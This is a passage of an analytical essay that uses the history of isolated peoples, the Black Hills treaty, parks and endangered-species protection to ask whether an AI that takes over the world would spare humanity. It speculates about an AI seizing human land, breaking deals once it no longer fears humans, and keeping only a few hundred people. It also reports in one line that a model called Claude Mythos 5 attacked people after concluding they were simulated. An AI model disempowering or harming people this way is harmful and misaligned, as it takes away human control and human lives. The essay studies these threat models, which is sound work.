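Official counts are lower. Brazil's government lists 114 groups and has confirmed that 29 exist, according to Brasil 247 (2026). Mongabay's *Indigenous delegates at the U.N. raise alarm on voluntary isolated peoples* (2025) reports that an international working group on isolated peoples has records of 188 groups in South America, but that governments officially recognize only 60. The totals also depend on what counts as a group. Brazil counts eight groups of isolated Yanomami separately, while Survival International counts Peru's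 Mashco Piro, about 750 people living in several groups, as one people.

Outsiders can kill isolated peoples without meaning to, because these peoples have little immunity to diseases such as influenza. Survival International says disease typically kills more than 80 percent of a newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon. To spare them, a government therefore has to keep loggers, miners and missionaries off their land as well as refrain from attacking them. An AI would likewise have to restrain its own industry to spare humanity.

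The group reports that logging threatens nearly 65 percent of isolated peoples and mining more than 40 percent, and warns that almost half of these peoples could be gone within ten years. The working group's secretary, Daniel Aristizabal, said he didn't have enough information to endorse that forecast but agreed that the situation was critical, according to Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025).

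### Two Indian islands

The Sentinelese live alone on North Sentinel, an Indian island of about 60 square kilometres, and shoot arrows at people who come too close. From the 1960s to the 1990s, Indian officials occasionally tried to befriend them with coconuts and other gifts. On one visit the officials left a doll and a pig on the shore, and the islanders speared both. After the 2004 tsunami, the Coast Guard sent a helicopter to check on the islanders, and one of them aimed an arrow at it. India now bans outsiders from coming within five kilometres of the island and describes its policy as "eyes on, hands off", according to Arab News' *Encroaching world threatens India's last 'uncontacted' tribe*.

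The policy is humane, but it requires India to give up very little. Drishti IAS, an exam-preparation website, mentions researchers who think outsiders left the Sentinelese alone even in colonial times because their land had little commercial value. The website is a weak source, but India's plans for another island in the same territory fit the explanation.

Great Nicobar is home to the Shompen, most of whom also avoid outsiders. The island lies near a major shipping route, and the government wants to build a port, an airport, a power plant and a city there. According to India's Press Information Bureau, the government is removing 73 square kilometres, about a tenth, from the island's tribal reserve. That area and North Sentinel each make up about 0.002 percent of India. Based only on that share, we would expect India to leave both alone.

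The government says it won't allow the project to displace any tribal people and will add 77 square kilometres to the reserve elsewhere, so the reserve will grow slightly on paper. But the extra land won't protect the Shompen from diseases that new residents bring. In 2024, 39 genocide scholars warned the government that going ahead with the project would amount to genocide, Mongabay reported.

The islands differ in more than the value of their land. Some Shompen deal with outsiders, whereas the Sentinelese have killed several intruders, including an American missionary in 2018. These attacks may have protected the Sentinelese as much as the low value of their island did.

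### Timber and cattle in the Amazon

Brazil has made a much larger concession than India. According to Survival International, 88 of Brazil's isolated groups live on 75 million hectares of rainforest that the government recognizes, at least partly, as Indigenous land. That is almost 9 percent of the country, although other Indigenous peoples share much of it. The other 36 groups live on land without such status.

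Even recognized land can be hard to protect if it is valuable. Bruno Pereira, a Brazilian expert on isolated peoples who was murdered by illegal fishermen in 2022, warned of enormous land and mining interests in three territories, including Ituna Itatá. He said the territories were worth "millions and millions" of reais, according to Brasil de Fato. Survival International says that officials under President Jair Bolsonaro conspired to hide evidence of isolated people in Ituna Itatá so that ranchers could use the land for cattle.

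Officials and companies elsewhere have also denied that such people exist. In 2007 Peru's president, Alan García, claimed that environmentalists opposed to oil drilling had invented them. Someone who believes a forest is empty doesn't have to choose between protecting its inhabitants and extracting its oil. Claude Mythos 5 avoided a similar choice when it wrongly concluded that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation.

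In 2002, Peru created a reserve of about 830,000 hectares, or 0.65 percent of the country, for the Mashco Piro and other isolated peoples. A government study in 2016 recommended expanding the reserve, but logging companies hold concessions in the area it would add. In late 2026, a government commission decided to revisit the study instead of expanding the reserve, according to ABC News' *Peru's move to reconsider protections for Mashco Piro raises fears* (2026). Clashes between loggers and the Mashco Piro killed at least two loggers in 2024, and nobody knows whether any Mashco Piro died.

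Ramon Rivero, a former head of the Peruvian office that protects isolated peoples, wants the government to complete the expansion and consider compensating the logging companies. Compensation would make the expansion easier for the companies to accept, but taxpayers would have to be willing to pay for it. Isolated peoples can't vote for politicians who would spend the money, and critics quoted in PBS's *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* (2025) say this is one reason governments give them low priority.

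### Gold in the Black Hills

A government may also concede land when it seems unimportant and take it back when it becomes valuable. In 1868 the United States signed the Treaty of Fort Laramie with the Sioux and their allies. The government reserved a large territory for them, including the Black Hills in what is now South Dakota, and promised to keep unauthorized outsiders away. It could take back any of this land only if three-quarters of their adult men agreed.

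Few settlers wanted the Black Hills at the time. Then, in 1874, an army expedition under George Custer reported finding gold there. The country was in a depression, and thousands of prospectors set out for the hills. At first the army turned some of them back. The Sioux refused the government's 1875 offer of $6 million for the hills. President Ulysses Grant and his advisers then quietly decided that the army would stop keeping prospectors out.

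War broke out the following year. By then the Sioux depended on government food, partly because the buffalo were disappearing, and Congress refused to fund more rations unless they gave up the hills. Only about 10 percent of adult Sioux men signed the new agreement. Congress took the land anyway in February 1877.

In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million, the estimated value of the land in 1877, plus interest. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back.

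The U.S. government took about 7.3 million acres in the Black Hills from the Sioux, roughly 0.4 percent of what is now the contiguous United States. The land's estimated value was around 0.2 percent of the country's output in 1877. The country could easily have managed without it, and was growing richer. But the discovery of gold raised the opportunity cost of keeping the treaty with the Sioux, and the government's concern for them didn't rise to match.

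Kindness also probably had little to do with the treaty. The Lakota leader Red Cloud had just fought a successful war against the army's forts along a trail to the goldfields of Montana, and the government agreed to abandon the forts to make peace with people who could still do it serious harm. Humanity might get similar terms from an AI that still feared it, but could lose them once the AI grew stronger.

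### Land for wild species

Governments have set aside far more land for nature than for isolated peoples. In 2024 protected and conserved areas covered 17.6 percent of the world's land and inland waters, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's monitoring centre. One reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay about sunlight suggested that asking an AI to spare Earth would be like asking people to set aside national parks. Earth makes up about 0.2 percent of the mass of the Sun's planets, so the AI would be giving up a smaller share than governments have.

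Another reader objected that parks make up a much smaller share of the land when it is weighted by economic productivity. The first reader replied that parks are unproductive partly because the law forbids logging or building cities there. Both have a point, since a forest near a city may produce nothing only because it is a park, but many parks are on land that few people would have used anyway.

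In 2009 the ecologist Lucas Joppa and the economist Alexander Pfaff examined protected areas in 147 countries. In most of them, protected land was higher, steeper and farther from roads and cities than other land. It also tended to be less suitable for farming, so most of it was in little immediate danger of being cleared.

In 2011 Joppa and Pfaff estimated how much protecting land reduced clearing by comparing protected land with unprotected land that was just as steep and remote. Suppose people clear 2 percent of a country's protected forest, 5 percent of similar unprotected forest, and 10 percent of all unprotected forest. Protection then saved 3 percent of the protected forest, not the 8 percent suggested by a comparison with all unprotected forest. Comparing similar land lowered the estimated benefit by at least half in about 80 percent of the countries studied. Protection still reduced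 the clearing of natural land in three-quarters of the countries.

Governments do give up something for nature, but much less than the size of their parks suggests. Spending on conservation is also modest. *Financing Nature*, a 2020 report by the Paulson Institute and two partners, estimated that the world spent $124 billion to $143 billion on protecting nature in 2019, or about 0.15 percent of global output. It estimated that $722 billion to $967 billion a year would be needed by 2030, much of it to make farming less destructive. Governments spent roughly two to four times as much on subsidies that harm nature as the world spent on protecting it.

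A share of 0.15 percent is about 1,500 times Paul Christiano's threshold of a millionth. But some of the money protects water supplies, fisheries and tourist attractions that people use. Spending on animals with no economic use is better evidence that people care about the animals themselves.

### Paying for useless animals

By 1982 only 22 California condors remained. Five years later, biologists captured the last wild ones and began rebuilding the population in zoos, where keepers fed chicks with puppets that looked like adult condors. More than 500 condors are alive today, over half of them in the wild. The birds still need regular testing and treatment for lead poisoning, which they get from eating animals that hunters have shot. The programme costs several million dollars a year, even though letting the condor die out would have caused almost no economic loss.

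Americans have also protected animals when it meant giving up something valuable. In the early 1990s, lawsuits over the northern spotted owl stopped most logging in the old forests of the Pacific Northwest. The government adopted a new plan for these forests in 1994, and timber harvests on federal land there fell by more than 80 percent from 1980s levels. Many campaigners cared more about the ancient trees than about the owl. The owl has also continued to decline, partly because a larger owl has moved into its range. But the restrictions have lasted for decades on land that loggers wanted.

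In 1978 the Supreme Court halted the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee because it threatened the habitat of a small fish called the snail darter. The government had already spent more than $100 million on the dam, but the Endangered Species Act made no exception for expensive projects, so the court didn't weigh the dam against the fish. A year later Congress exempted the dam from the law, even though a committee of senior officials had found that the dam wasn't worth finishing. The snail darter survived because biologists moved some of the fish to other rivers and because there were other populations, which were discovered later.

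A rule that ignores costs can therefore protect the weak for a while, but only if those who can change it choose not to. This is a problem for the hope that an AI might simply have a rule against killing. Such a rule would protect people much better if the AI didn't want to change it.

People sometimes fail to save a species even when saving it would take very little. By 2006 scientists were warning that the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a bat weighing about three grams, was heading for extinction. The Australian government waited until July 2009 to approve an attempt to capture the last few for breeding. The capture team couldn't catch any, and nobody has detected the bat since that August. Australia could easily have afforded to act earlier, and the rescue didn't require giving up any valuable land.

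### Did people spare the weak out of kindness?

Much of this history supports Christiano's view that people care at least slightly about weaker creatures. Brazil, India and Peru have reserved land for people who offer nothing in return, and zoos have spent decades raising condors. The prospectors in the Black Hills and the ranchers in the Amazon expected to gain a lot, so their behaviour doesn't refute his claim that people wouldn't kill for a trivial gain.

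These cases also involved much larger sacrifices than an AI might face. The Black Hills make up about 0.4 percent of the contiguous United States, while a patient AI might lose a ten-billionth of its resources through a month's delay. The first share is about 40 million times the second. A government that broke a treaty over 0.4 percent of its land might well have kept it over a few square metres. The pipistrelle is the best counterexample, because it died out even though saving it would have required very little.

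A sceptic in the comments on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* pointed to Indigenous peoples and extinct species, and argued that an AI would have to want humanity's survival enough to act on it. Another reader replied that people do put some effort into saving endangered species, and that a similar share of an AI's resources would keep humanity alive. That is true if the AI's concern would lead it to set aside a share of whatever it has. But people protected much of the land in parks because they had little other use for it, so parks are weaker evidence that people would set aside a share of everything they own.

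In the essay itself, Nesov argues that conquered peoples, like farm animals, were mistreated because others could get something out of them, whereas a superintelligence would need nothing from humans. This is a good argument against expecting an AI to exploit people, but it doesn't apply so well to dispossession. The prospectors wanted gold, and the Sioux were in the way. In Brazil, ranchers hired gunmen who massacred the Akuntsu to clear land for cattle. Only seven Akuntsu were alive when outsiders contacted them in 1995, and Survival International says that three remain. Like the ranchers, an AI could have no use for the people themselves and still want the land under their cities for its factories.

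Nesov could reply that Earth would matter very little to an AI that could use the rest of the solar system. But until the AI had expanded into space, people would be living on the most valuable land available to it. In the historical cases, the strong have been most likely to break their promises when weaker peoples lived on land the strong valued.

One difference between an AI and the United States of the 1870s is more hopeful. Many of the prospectors were poor, and a little gold could change their lives, so the government had to choose between the treaty and thousands of its own citizens. A single AI in control of the world would have no poor prospectors to satisfy, and could compare the value of Earth directly with everything else it owned. If many AIs were competing, though, some might be in the prospectors' position, with a lot to gain from being the first to use a piece of land.

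The weak have also had allies among the strong. Mongabay's *Peru faces hearing over threats to uncontacted Indigenous groups in the Amazon* (2026) reports that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held a hearing in September 2026 on whether Peru had violated the rights of the Mashco Piro and two other peoples. An Indigenous federation and a group of environmental lawyers brought the case for the Mashco Piro. People living under AIs would have allies like these only if some of the AIs cared about them and had enough power to influence the others.

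Even successful protection may not give the weak what they want. Biologists saved the California condor by taking every wild bird into captivity and rebuilding the species from the 27 condors then alive. An AI that cared about humanity as people care about condors might keep a few hundred humans and consider the species safe.
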